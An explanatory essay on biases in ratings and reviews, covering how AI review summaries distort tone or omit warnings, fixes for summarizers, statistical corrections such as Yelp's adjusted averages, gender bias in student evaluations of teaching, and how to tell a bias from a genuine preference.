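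They also found that products likely to have fake reviews received more positive summaries than others with the same average rating. After Amazon introduced summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of products with poor marks from a review-checking service improved by about 20 percent on average, while those of products that Amazon sells itself worsened by about 10 percent. This is a preliminary draft, and the sales figures are less reliable than the finding about summaries because the two groups differ in more than their reviews. The mechanism is convincing, however, and it shows how the kinds of fidelity differ. If 30 of the heater's 80 positive reviews were fake, "one in five reviewers report an overheating plug" would still describe the reviews exactly, but the share among the 70 genuine reviewers would be 29 percent.

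Alessa and colleagues report that models play down praise, while the other studies mostly find that summaries exaggerate it. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the reviews being summarized. A long review by one person usually contains its own reservations, and a model that condenses it can easily produce something more neutral. A hundred reviews of a popular hotel contain a few serious complaints among much praise, and a system that looks for common themes will drop the complaints. The same system would presumably be too negative about a hotel that most guests hated. The studies also used different models and different measures of tone. An operator therefore can't correct summaries by subtracting a single, general figure for AI positivity.

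### What readers take from a slanted summary

The fall in Ctrip's hotel ratings is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. The site added AI summaries at different times in different cities, starting in late 2023, so researchers could compare hotels in five cities that had summaries with hotels that didn't have them yet. This keeps a bad season for all hotels from being mistaken for an effect of the summaries. In the separate experiment on expectations, the slanted summaries hardly affected what people expected about checkable facts such as distance, but their other expectations rose, which suggests that they didn't fully discount the slant. However, the researchers chose that slant, so the experiment doesn't show that Ctrip's own summaries were too positive. The ratings may also have fallen because different people were writing reviews. In the Singapore study, the guests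 who kept reviewing wrote longer and more specific reviews.

In July 2026, several news stories described the risk more dramatically. They included Euronews' *Tripadvisor AI review summaries are ‘potentially life-threatening’* (2026), Agarwal's *AI wants to summarize it all* (2026) on the technology site Digital Trends, and, in German, Meier's *KI blendet bei Tripadvisor negative Hotel-Bewertungen und Warnungen aus* (2026), about missing warnings of food poisoning and harassment. They are all based on the Which? investigation that found the "spotless" resort in Cape Verde, so counting them as separate confirmations would be like counting copied ratings as independent ones. To learn how often summaries omit such warnings, somebody would have to check a random sample of hotels.

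### Repairing the summarizer

An operator can try to remove these distortions without changing the reviewers' opinions. Lei and colleagues did this by training a summarizer with a penalty for departing from the average tone of the reviews, which cut its error from 0.18 to 0.15. But tone is a crude target, because a complaint about the heater's colour could lower it as much as one about its plug. That is partly why they also rewarded similarity of content.

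Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and every problem. One remedy made the model less likely to choose negative words. With one Llama model, it reduced changes of tone from 14.5 to 13.6 percent of product reviews, but it raised the share of summaries that dwelt on the opening of the review from 7.0 to 18.4 percent. For the heater, discouraging negative words would make the model less likely to write the sentence a buyer most needs.

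Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, take the decision about what reviewers think away from the model that writes the summary. A language model first turns each review into a list of opinions, such as "noise: good" or "safety: bad". A program then searches for the overall description that disagrees least with all the lists. In the simplest version it adds up the disagreements and picks

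$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(\omega, K_i),$$

where $K_i$ is reviewer $i$'s list and $d$ counts the points on which a description $\omega$ contradicts it. For the heater, eighty lists don't mention safety. Describing safety as good would contradict twenty lists and describing it as bad would contradict none, so the program reports the fault although only a fifth of reviewers raised it. (It would do the same for one reviewer who alone complained of a smell, so the summary still needs counts.) Only then does a language model put the result into sentences.

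Aghaebe and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with GPT-4.1 grading the summaries from 1 to 10. A small Llama model scored 1.31 for conveying how common each opinion was when it combined the reviews itself, and 6.62 when the program combined them first. GPT-5 scored 6.83 without the program. A strong model may therefore not need it, but the program lets an operator inspect and change the rule for combining opinions.

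All these repairs make the summary match the reviews as people wrote them, which is different from correcting the reviewers. In the hotel notation, ignoring scatter, the reviews average $\theta + b$, where $\theta$ is the target and $b$ is the error that guests share. If the summarizer adds its own shift $s$, readers receive $\theta + b + s$. The operator has both the reviews and the summary, so it can estimate $s$ by comparing them, provided the comparison is fair, but it needs outside information to estimate $b$. Fake reviews need both repair and correction. Limiting them to their share of the summary is a repair, while removing them is a correction and requires evidence about who wrote them.

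Fixing a summarizer can even leave readers further from the truth. Suppose the hotel's reviews run 0.3 stars too high and the summarizer makes guests sound 0.3 stars less pleased than they were. The two errors cancel, so readers get the true 4.0, and fixing only the summarizer would give them 4.3. The fix is still worth making, because the next software update could change $s$ without anybody noticing, and an operator who hasn't measured $s$ may later blame guests for the summarizer's error.

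## What a correction is and what it must know

Once a summarizer reports its reviews accurately, any remaining error comes from the reviewers. To remove it, an operator needs a target quantity, a model of how the bias enters the evaluations, and an estimate of the bias's size. For the invented hotel, the target is what guests in general thought. The model is that the front desk's selection and the visible running average raise every rating by the same amount, and the estimate is 0.3 stars. An operator who prints 4.3 as the opinion of guests in general has also made all three choices, with the bias estimated at zero.

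### When subtracting helps

Let $b$ be the shared error in an average and $c$ the amount that the operator subtracts. The remaining error is $b - c$, so the correction reduces squared error when

$$(b-c)^2 < b^2, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad c\,(c-2b) < 0.$$

If ratings run high, $b$ is positive and the condition holds only for $c$ between 0 and $2b$. An operator can therefore subtract too much and still reduce the error, as long as the correction is less than twice the bias. Suppose the hotel's ratings are 0.3 stars too high and the operator subtracts 0.2. The squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.01. If the ratings are only 0.1 too high and the operator subtracts 0.3, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

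The operator has to estimate $c$. If the estimate comes from separate data, is right on average and has variance $v$, subtracting it changes the expected squared error from $b^2$ to $v$, so the correction helps only if the standard error of the estimate is smaller than the bias. Subtracting half the estimate is safer because it leaves an expected squared error of $b^2/4 + v/4$, which is an improvement whenever $v$ is less than $3b^2$. In the harmful case above, subtracting half of 0.3 would have left the score 0.05 too low instead of 0.1 too high.

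Now suppose the operator measures the bias with 25 guests whom the front desk didn't select and who didn't see the average. It subtracts their mean from the main average to estimate the bias, then subtracts that estimate from the main average. The hundred original ratings cancel out, so the corrected score is just the mean of the 25 guests' ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error of that score is 0.04. The uncorrected average's error is 0.10 if the bias is 0.3 (0.09 from bias and 0.01 from scatter), but only 0.02 if the bias is 0.1, so the operator would do better to keep the hundred biased ratings when the bias is small.

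Pooling the comparison over many hotels gives a precise estimate of the average bias, but the bias varies from hotel to hotel. Suppose it is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.3 stars and a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting 0.3 from every hotel's score cuts the average squared bias from 0.13 to 0.04. It also makes the score less accurate at every hotel whose own bias is below 0.15, which is about 23 percent of them. A traveller comparing hundreds of hotels should welcome this correction, but the owner of a hotel whose score became less accurate has a legitimate complaint.

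### How the bias enters

Subtraction works for an error that moves every score by about the same amount, but self-selection requires reweighting the scores. In the earlier hotel example, dividing the 45 fours by their 5 percent response rate and the 20 ones by their 20 percent rate restores the true average of 3.7. This method, called inverse propensity scoring, works only if the operator knows the response rates.

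Conformity is harder. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, analysed a simple model in which people rate an item up or down, one after another. A share $p$ would like the item if they knew nobody else's opinion. Each new rating is positive with probability

$$a\,p + (1-a)\,\bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the share of positive ratings so far and $a$ is the weight that people give to their own opinion. The first rater has nobody to follow. In the extreme case everyone else copies that first rating, so if $p$ is 0.7, seven items in ten end up with 100 percent approval and three in ten with none. Averaged over items, approval is still 70 percent, and Knyazev and Oosterhuis prove that this holds for any amount of copying in the model. No constant can repair these scores, because some are too high and others too low.

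Collecting more ratings reduces the error only slowly. If people give their own opinion a constant weight of 0.1, the model implies that the typical error shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many ratings, compared with four times as many if the ratings were independent. Knyazev and Oosterhuis adapted several existing remedies and found none with both theoretical guarantees and reliable performance. Their model treats likes and dislikes symmetrically, but in Muchnik's experiment a free upvote had a lasting effect and a free downvote did not, so copying on that site also raised the overall average.

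### An adjusted average for Yelp

Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, built a much fuller correction for Yelp. They aimed to estimate a restaurant's current quality on the scale of a reviewer with average habits. They used the 134,730 star ratings that Yelp displayed for 4,101 Seattle restaurants between October 2004 and February 2010, but not the text of the reviews.

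In their model, a diner's visit produces a signal $s$, which equals the restaurant's true quality plus noise. The size of the noise measures the reviewer's accuracy. The diner then turns the signal into a rating $x$:

$$x = \ell + (1-w)\,s + w\,m.$$

Here $\ell$ is the reviewer's leniency, which is negative for a stringent reviewer. Leniency depends on factors such as how many reviews the reviewer has written and how far the restaurant is from their usual choices. The term $m$ is the best guess of the restaurant's quality, based on all earlier ratings and the reviewer's own visit. The social weight $w$ moves the rating toward the crowd's view when it is positive and away from it when it is negative.

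Quality also changes, since chefs leave and waiters get sloppy. The model lets it wander at random, by a typical 0.13 stars a quarter. To calculate the adjusted score, the algorithm works backwards from each rating, removing the leniency and the social weight to recover the signal. It then updates its estimate of quality, $\hat q$:

$$\hat q_{\text{new}} = \hat q_{\text{old}} + K\,(s - \hat q_{\text{old}}), \qquad K = \frac{V}{V+\sigma^2},$$

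where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reviewer's noise and $V$ is the uncertainty about the restaurant's quality just before the review. $V$ grows with the time since the last review, so a new report counts for more after a long gap. Engineers know this method as a Kalman filter.

With one review a month and the noise that Dai and colleagues estimated, about 0.95 stars, $K$ settles near 0.08. If the estimate stands at 3.8 and a diner has a 2.8-star evening, it drops to 3.72. A plain average over 100 reviews would barely move, to 3.79. About half the weight in the adjusted score rests on the latest nine reviews. (This makes the score more vulnerable to a fake review on the day it appears, but the effect also fades sooner.)

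The estimated social weights are small. For reviewers with Yelp's "elite" badge, which goes to prolific reviewers who write well, the weight is 0.012, with a standard error of 0.022, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For everyone else it is −0.122. If a visit was one star worse than the earlier ratings implied, a non-elite diner would rate the restaurant about 1.11 stars below them, as if to stress the disagreement, and an elite diner would rate it 0.99 stars below.

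These weights depend heavily on the rest of the model. When Dai and colleagues assumed that quality never changes, both groups seemed to follow the crowd, with weights of 0.24 for elite reviewers and 0.14 for the others. A restaurant that improves gets a run of rising ratings, which can be mistaken for copying if the model doesn't allow for improvement. In another version, reviewers look only at the plain average instead of decoding every earlier review, and the weights become 0.07 for elite reviewers and −0.007 for the others. The version with decoding fits the data better, though it is hard to believe that diners do it. But the social weights have little effect on the adjusted scores, which differ from plain averages mainly because quality changes over time and ratings tend to fall as a restaurant gets older.

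### One decline, two corrected scores

A restaurant's ratings may fall because its first enthusiasts give way to more critical diners, or because the cooking gets worse. Dai and colleagues couldn't tell from the data which explanation was right, so they calculated adjusted scores under each. They then compared these scores with plain averages at the last recorded review of each of the 3,345 restaurants that had at least three ratings.

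| Restaurants whose plain average is | If reviewers became harsher | If quality fell |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.15 stars from the adjusted score | 41.38% | 18.95% |
| More than 0.25 stars from the adjusted score | 19.1% | 5.33% |
| Too low by more than 0.15 stars | 38.09% | 5.05% |
| Too high by more than 0.15 stars | 3.29% | 13.90% |

Even the usual direction of the correction depends on the explanation. Most of the restaurants whose scores move by more than 0.15 stars deserve a higher score if reviewers became harsher, and a lower one if quality fell. The model predicts that a review written six years after a restaurant's first will be 0.38 stars lower than one written after 18 months (0.48 if the restaurant serves the cuisine of a particular foreign country). The algorithm should add those 0.38 stars back if the reviewers changed but not if the food did, so the two explanations give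 the same old restaurant "corrected" scores that are 0.38 stars apart, more than the whole bias at the invented hotel. A gap of that size will often change the displayed half star, and *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* gives evidence that this affects an independent restaurant's revenue.

Dai and colleagues think both explanations are partly true, so the right score probably lies between the two. They checked whether later diners were a worse match for a restaurant than earlier ones, and found that the restaurant was about as close to both groups' usual cuisines and prices. That counts slightly against the harsher-reviewer explanation, but people who like the same cuisine can still differ in how easily they are pleased. Ratings from the same diners year after year would be much better evidence, but Yelp's public data can't provide them because the site displays only one review per person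 for each restaurant.

The data also leave out people who stayed away and people who ate there but wrote nothing. The model controls for some features of reviewers, such as how often they review, but it can't recover the opinions of people who didn't write a review. In a study of eBay that Dai and colleagues describe, Nosko and Tadelis had transaction records, so they could count the buyers who left no feedback. They also tested their corrected measure on an outcome. When eBay moved sellers with better corrected scores up its search results, more buyers kept using the site.

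The Yelp model has had no such test. In simulations its adjusted score comes closer to true quality than the plain average does, but the simulated ratings follow the model's own assumptions. Dai and colleagues also report that averages over the latest 6, 12 or 18 months do worse than the plain average, but they judge both against the adjusted score itself.

They also surveyed 239 people online in 2016. When choosing a restaurant, 93.7 percent used the average rating, 56.9 percent looked at the number of reviews, and only about a third looked at changes over time. Yet 86.6 percent said they gave recent reviews more weight. These answers are good support for current quality as the target, since most readers want recency to count and few check the trend. They don't show that the algorithm finds current quality, and they don't clearly support weighting by type of reviewer, because 69.9 percent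 ignored how complete a reviewer's profile was.

### Lenient and harsh reviewers in written summaries

Written reviews vary in leniency too. One guest calls every decent hotel "fine" and another calls every decent hotel "wonderful", so their reviews of the same stay will sound quite different. Tay (2019), in *Not All Reviews Are Equal*, proposed estimating each reviewer's leniency and favourite topics from the reviews they write and the ratings they give. A summarizer would then use this information to balance opinions from different kinds of reviewer. (Whether leniency is an error or a taste is a separate question.)

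The proposal needs each reviewer's rating history, which is often missing. In the Seattle data, the median reviewer had rated two restaurants, far too few to tell a generous reviewer from one who had two good dinners. The proposal also doesn't specify what mix of reviewers counts as "balanced". If nine in ten reviewers are lenient, giving the lenient and harsh groups equal space makes each harsh reviewer count nine times as much as each lenient one.

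Later projects on balanced summaries have focused on the summarizer rather than the reviewers. The systems of Lei and colleagues and Aghaebe and colleagues match a summary to the tone or the listed opinions of its reviews, and both accept those reviews as they are. *REFER* (2025) instructs a language model to count the reviews on each side and then write a summary that reflects those counts. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), human judges read the reviews alongside automatically extracted lists of the distinct positive and negative opinions, and check what share of each list a summary mentions. By this measure, a summary that mentions 80 percent of the negative opinions and 50 percent of the positive ones leans negative, however many people held each opinion. None of these four methods would detect that a complaint came from someone who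 complains about every hotel. Tay's idea is a correction because it would change how much the evaluations count, and it needs evidence about people that the reviews of one hotel can't supply.

### Student evaluations of teaching

Universities use students' ratings of their teachers in decisions about hiring and promotion. *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness* (Boring, Ottoboni and Stark, 2016) uses final exams as an external standard, which is rare in this field. At a French university, 4,423 first-year students filled in 23,001 evaluations of 379 instructors over five years. The university assigned instructors to small classes more or less at random, and nearly every student responded, so self-selection was hardly a problem. In five of the six subjects, all classes in a course took the same anonymously graded final exam.

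If ratings measured teaching, classes that rated their instructor highly should have done better on the exam. But the average correlation between ratings and exam scores was only 0.04. Ratings were more strongly related to the grades students had received during the term (0.16) and to having a male instructor (0.09). The men's students did slightly worse on the exam (−0.06), so better teaching doesn't explain the men's higher ratings.

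Boring and colleagues also reanalysed an American experiment in which two assistants, a man and a woman, each taught one online class under their own name and one under the other's. All four classes got their work back at the same time, but students rated the assistant's promptness 0.80 points higher on a five-point scale when they believed the assistant was a man.

The bias came mainly from male students in France and from female students in the American experiment. Boring and colleagues conclude that it depends on too many factors to adjust for. Some of their evidence is weak, since the American result rests on 43 evaluations, and the differences between French subjects (correlations from 0.04 in political science to 0.11 in history) could largely be chance. Results vary in other research too. *Detecting Gender Bias in Course Evaluations* (2024) found lower scores for courses with female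 examiners, with a larger gap in courses taught in Swedish than in English. *Responsible Institutional Analytics* (Marques, Ortiz-Beltrán and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which women receive lower ratings and others with no significant difference.

"Impossible" is too strong if the aim is to reduce average error. Men got higher ratings in all six French subjects, so a small upward adjustment for women would probably have made those ratings fairer on average. But a promotion committee judges one person at a time. A woman whose students weren't biased would get an increase she didn't need, and one whose students were heavily biased would get too small an increase, much like the 23 percent of hotels that a correct average adjustment makes worse.

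A larger difficulty is that gender explains little of the error. Removing its effect entirely from the French ratings would raise their correlation with exam results only from 0.04 to roughly 0.05, if the average correlations are combined in the standard way. The corrected ratings would be somewhat fairer to women but would still measure almost nothing of what students learned. A committee that saw the words "adjusted for bias" might mistakenly trust them more than before.

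Marques and colleagues left the numbers unchanged and tried to help people interpret them. Their chatbot prompts users of university data to consider factors such as class size, gender and missing data before drawing conclusions. In interviews, it led participants to notice factors they had overlooked. However, everyone interpreted each chart first without the chatbot and then again with it, so the second look may account for some of the improvement.

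### Preventing bias at collection

An operator can often change how it collects ratings instead of adjusting them afterward. For example, it can shuffle the order of two chatbot answers with almost no effort. It can also hide earlier ratings until a person has submitted their own. On sites where buyers and sellers rate each other, it can hide both reviews until both are in, so that neither side can retaliate in its own review, as eBay's sellers could.

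Some of the best evidence for prevention comes from studies of recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like something. When a site displays its prediction, the user's own rating moves toward it, an effect called anchoring. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) compared an algorithm that adjusts such ratings afterwards with displays designed to limit anchoring. Adjusting the ratings afterwards proved "very problematic", most likely because anchoring varies so much between users and items. The student evaluations presented the same obstacle, but here the researchers knew exactly what had caused the bias.

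Attempts to prevent bias have only partly succeeded. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports randomized laboratory experiments in which showing a prediction as a graphic distorted ratings less than showing it as a number, but no display removed the effect. For student evaluations, *Teaching at Scale* (2025) recommends reminding students to focus on the course and to be aware of possible bias. Earlier research found that such reminders modestly reduced biased answers.

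Hiding a hotel's average on the review form also comes late, because the guest probably saw the 4.3 stars when booking and chose the hotel partly for that reason. Hiding the average from people who are still choosing would remove this influence, but it would also take away the information they came for. Changing the form also can't correct the millions of ratings a site already holds.

These two approaches work best together. In an experiment by Salganik and colleagues, which Knyazev and Oosterhuis describe, people browsed the same 48 songs in random order. One group saw no download counts, while each of eight other groups saw its own members' counts. Apart from the very best and worst songs, the final rankings differed greatly between groups. The group without counts showed what people chose independently, which gave a baseline for comparing the others. A review site could hide the average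 from a small random share of its users and use their ratings to estimate how much seeing the average shifts everyone else's.

Past ratings alone rarely provide that estimate. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* reports that debiasing from past ratings alone is unlikely to work and proposes two methods that use additional information a platform can collect. In its simulations, a system that trains on ratings it has distorted becomes less accurate over time, and large biases do disproportionate damage. An operator that plans to correct ratings should therefore start collecting that information early.

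### The argument for correction

The case for correcting evaluations can be set out in five premises:

1. Readers use the output to learn about the target quantity, not to learn what evaluators said.
2. The evaluations miss that target in a consistent direction.
3. The operator can estimate the error well enough to bring the output closer to the target.
4. Readers can't make the adjustment as well themselves.
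5. No other remedy would serve readers better, once its costs are counted.

If all five hold, an operator that leaves the average alone knowingly gives readers a worse answer to their question than it could.

The survey of restaurant-goers supports the claim about what readers want, at least for restaurants, where most people care about their next meal rather than one somebody ate years ago. The claim is weaker for films or novels, because their quality doesn't change after release and people reading their reviews may be curious about opinion for its own sake.

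An operator can't safely assume that a bias pushes ratings in a consistent direction. Prompted reviews ran high at retailers and low when Airbnb offered coupons, and in the bandwagon model the error is upward for some items and downward for others. The downward trend on Yelp is harder still to correct, because the operator doesn't know whether it contains any error. An operator needs evidence from its own site, preferably from an experiment.

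Most proposed corrections are likely to fail because they get the size of the bias wrong. Defenders of correction make the good point that declining to correct also relies on an estimate, zero, which nobody has shown to be the best guess. The algebra supports them up to a point, since an operator who is confident of the bias's direction can improve the result with a small enough adjustment, even without knowing the exact size. This justifies cautious corrections rather than full ones, and it doesn't apply when the direction is in doubt.

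Readers are badly placed to correct for bias themselves. They don't see who left no rating or how the site collected its ratings, and most of those surveyed relied on the average. But some already discount high ratings, and they would discount a score again after the site had corrected it without telling them. The operator can avoid this by announcing the correction, so the premise supports open correction much better than hidden correction.

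An elaborate adjustment is hard to justify where shuffling or hiding a number would remove most of the bias. It is too late to prevent bias in old ratings, so the alternative to adjusting them is to leave the plain average in place. Dai and colleagues, who favour better aggregation, concede that a plain average is transparent and uncontroversial. Yelp sells advertisements to the restaurants it rates, so if it adjusted their scores, some would suspect it of favouring its advertisers. A restaurant owner can check a plain average with a calculator, but to check an adjusted one, the owner would need every reviewer's history and would have to accept Yelp's view of why ratings fall.

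## Telling a bias from a preference

Suppose a hotel restaurant has two entrances and sends guests through one or the other at random. Guests who enter through the beautiful lobby rate the food 4.4 on average, while those who enter from the car park rate the same dishes 4.0. An aggregator's operator could treat the extra 0.4 as a halo effect and subtract it. But if a beautiful entrance is part of what people enjoy about dinner out, the correction would remove something they value from the rating. With more data, the operator could estimate the 0.4 more precisely, but still couldn't tell whether it is an error.

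### Three tests

Three tests can help tell a bias from a preference. In an invariance test, researchers change a feature that should make no difference, such as the order of two answers, and check whether the judgement changes. In a reflection test, they find out whether evaluators would withdraw a judgement if they learned what had caused it. In a test against an external standard, they check whether the judgement predicts a measured outcome, such as the exam results in the French study of teaching.

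A failed invariance test reveals an inconsistency, but often doesn't show which judgement to correct. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate this with an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, who let some students choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Everybody could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The gap is hard to justify, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

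Somebody also has to decide which features should make no difference. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest asking what would remain if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the car. The moment at which the person chose belongs to the act of choosing, and it drops out when somebody else decides. For a review, the equivalent is whether the next customer will experience the feature too. The next diner may well walk through the lobby, but the next user of a chatbot won't see its answer printed to the left of a rival's. (Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.)

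Leonard Savage once applied a reflection test to himself. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. The first choice is the same as the second, except that it adds an 89 percent chance of $500,000 to both options, so Savage's own theory of rational choice required him to choose the larger prize both times or neither time. He redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets, reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they doubt that his reasoning led to the only correct answer. Someone who started from a different description might have reversed the first preference instead.

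Where an external standard exists, it avoids these difficulties. Some households pay more than they need to for energy because they misread complicated tariffs. Infante and colleagues, who are sceptical of most talk of "mistaken" preferences, accept that this can reasonably be called a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of anyone's opinion of them. No comparable standard exists for ranking lobbies.

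### Position, halo and conformity

| | Invariance | Reflection | External standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a random order | Votes change with the order | Few voters would defend the effect | A random place predicts nothing about quality |
| Halo effect | Ratings change, but the other trait may matter to the reader | Evaluators often deny the influence | Clear errors about recorded facts, no standard for enjoyment |
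| Conformity | Ratings change, but earlier ratings carry information | Many evaluators would stand by their rating | Single ratings can improve while the average gets worse |

Position bias is the clearest case of error. In the earlier example of two equally good answers, A won 57 percent of votes when it came first, so it would win 43 percent when it came second. At least 14 voters in 100 would therefore change their vote if the order were reversed, and presumably few of them think an answer improves by appearing first. This argument holds only if the order is random, because on a site that sorts by quality, picking the first item can be a sensible shortcut.

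Even here, the voter may not have reasoned badly. Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. If SuperReasoner finds no sufficient reason to rank either food above the other, he can also take whichever is at the front without contradicting himself. A voter who can't choose between two answers might likewise go by their order. An aggregator should still remove the effect, whether or not the voter made a mistake, because a vote that depends on the order carries no information about which answer is better.

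Halo effects vary more in whether they count as biases. The gap in promptness ratings between supposedly male and female assistants in the American teaching experiment was an error whatever the students valued, because the dates on which work was returned are on record. The ratings of the Belgian teacher's looks are harder to classify. If a warm manner makes a face more pleasant to look at, the students who liked his face were reporting a genuine reaction. A reflection test would also be hard to run on them, since most denied being influenced. The researchers would first have had to show them both films to convince them.

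### The lobby and the wine

The lobby could have raised the food ratings in several ways. Guests may have guessed that a hotel with a well-kept lobby also has a well-run kitchen. They may have enjoyed dinner more because they arrived in a good mood, or they may have attributed their pleasure in the surroundings to the fish. The right correction depends on the reader. Someone who will walk through the lobby to dinner can expect an evening worth about 4.4, while someone who orders the fish by delivery should expect 4.0. A blind tasting would provide an external standard for the cooking but not for the whole evening.

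The operator must also avoid counting the lobby twice. If the overall score is the plain average of a food score and a decor score, the lobby raises it through decor and again, by 0.2, through food. Removing the halo from the food score would then be right even for readers who love lobbies.

Suppose diners rate the same wine 4.4 when the menu prices it at $90 and 3.8 when the menu prices it at $15. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, makes a distinction that is useful here, between direct judgements about what people care about for its own sake and indirect judgements about how to get it. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas in it, but it contains pears. Her mistake is in her belief about the box, not her taste in fruit. Bernheim would defer to people's direct judgements, and to indirect ones only if they rest on correct information.

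A drinker who says "I enjoyed the $90 glass more" is making a direct judgement, which the operator has no grounds for correcting. "The $90 wine is better made" is an indirect judgement, and it is false if both glasses came from the same bottle. Under a reflection test, some drinkers would probably withdraw their rating in embarrassment, while others would insist that the wine did taste better. But a reader who finds the wine at $15 may not enjoy it as much. The site would do better to show the ratings at each price than to subtract 0.6 from the higher rating.

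### When following the crowd is reasonable

A guest who follows earlier ratings may be using good evidence. Suppose two people stay at a guesthouse that nobody has rated, and one night gives each of them an equally noisy indication of its quality. The first has a five-star stay and posts 5. The second has a three-star stay but sees the 5, and knows that a single night can mislead and that the first guest's night is as informative as their own. If neither knew anything else beforehand, the second guest's best estimate of the quality under Bayes' rule is the average, so they post 4.

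The site averages 5 and 4 and displays 4.5, although the two stays together support 4. The first guest's night counts twice, once in that guest's own rating and again through its influence on the second guest's, so it carries three quarters of the weight.

If every later guest reasons in the same way, guest $i$ posts the average of the first $i$ stays. When single stays have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the site's average over $n$ ratings is

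$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\left(2n - 1 - \frac{1}{2} - \dots - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

For 100 guests, the variance of the site's average is $0.0195\,\sigma^2$, compared with $0.01\,\sigma^2$ if they had ignored one another, so the average is about as accurate as one of 51 independent ratings. Yet every guest after the first posted a more accurate rating by taking earlier ratings into account. The hundredth rating, which pools all hundred stays, is more accurate than the site's average of the hundred ratings.

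An operator who knew that guests reason this way could undo the double counting. The second guest's stay was worth $2 \times 4 - 5 = 3$ stars, and the same subtraction works for each later guest. Dai and colleagues' correction for Yelp similarly works backwards from a rating to the diner's own experience.

With thumbs up or down, the evidence can disappear for good. Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, each meal gives the right impression 70 percent of the time, and diners go by their own meal if the evidence is evenly balanced. After two thumbs up, a third diner who has a poor meal faces odds of

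$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{3}{7} = \frac{7}{3}$$

that the restaurant is good, or 70 percent, and reasonably posts another thumbs up. So does everyone afterwards. At a bad restaurant the first two diners will both have a good meal 9 percent of the time, and then the approval stays unanimous however many people vote. No reweighting can recover the poor meals that later diners kept to themselves, though a written review might mention the cold soup.

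This kind of conformity passes a reflection test, since the third diner could explain the vote and stand by it. Readers in Muchnik's experiment might have been less willing to, because the free upvote came from a random-number generator rather than a reader, but they couldn't have known that. An operator who corrects for reasonable conformity is removing duplicated evidence, not overruling anybody's preference. (A diner who simply enjoys a busy, popular restaurant is different. The next diner will probably find it busy too, so the popularity is more like the lobby.)

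### What behaviour cannot reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their irrationality, and that the usual remedy, a preference for simple explanations, doesn't help. Even a capable AI with plenty of data on people's choices therefore couldn't work out from that data alone which part is bias.

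They describe a person by two unknowns. A reward function $R$ records how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi$, where

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning rewards into actions) would turn that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Similarly, a displayed rating of 4.3 could be a true opinion of 4.0 plus a bias of 0.3, or 3.0 plus a bias of 1.3. Watching the person in more situations doesn't show which is right, even if the observer can predict every action perfectly.

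Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three absurd explanations then do very well:

- The person values exactly what they do, whatever it is, and is perfectly rational.
- The person values nothing and follows a fixed script.
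- The person values the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst option.

The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour each need little more than a record of that behaviour and a line or two of code. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strongly each bias acts and when. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a realistic account of a buyer needs a separate figure for each. Reversing the signs of both the values and the planner in an explanation barely changes its length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a guest who loves good food from one who hates it and always acts against that taste.

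The results about the absurd explanations and the reversed signs are theorems, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that realistic explanations are longer with examples, but it is a conjecture. It seems very likely true, and the reversed signs would be a problem even if it were false.

In their poker example, Alice holds a full house, which only four tens can beat, and Bob is betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants him to win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he does have them. The call alone doesn't show whether she wants to win or lose. Someone who could see Alice's reasoning might be able to tell whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would need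 to know what each part of that reasoning stood for.

Bernheim gives a case where even a correct model of choice doesn't settle whether a choice reflects a bias or a preference. In the model, people pick the option that scores highest on one scale among those that pass a threshold on another. One economist believes the first scale measures how noticeable an option is and the second how good it is. Another believes the reverse. They predict the same choices but disagree about which ones leave people better off.

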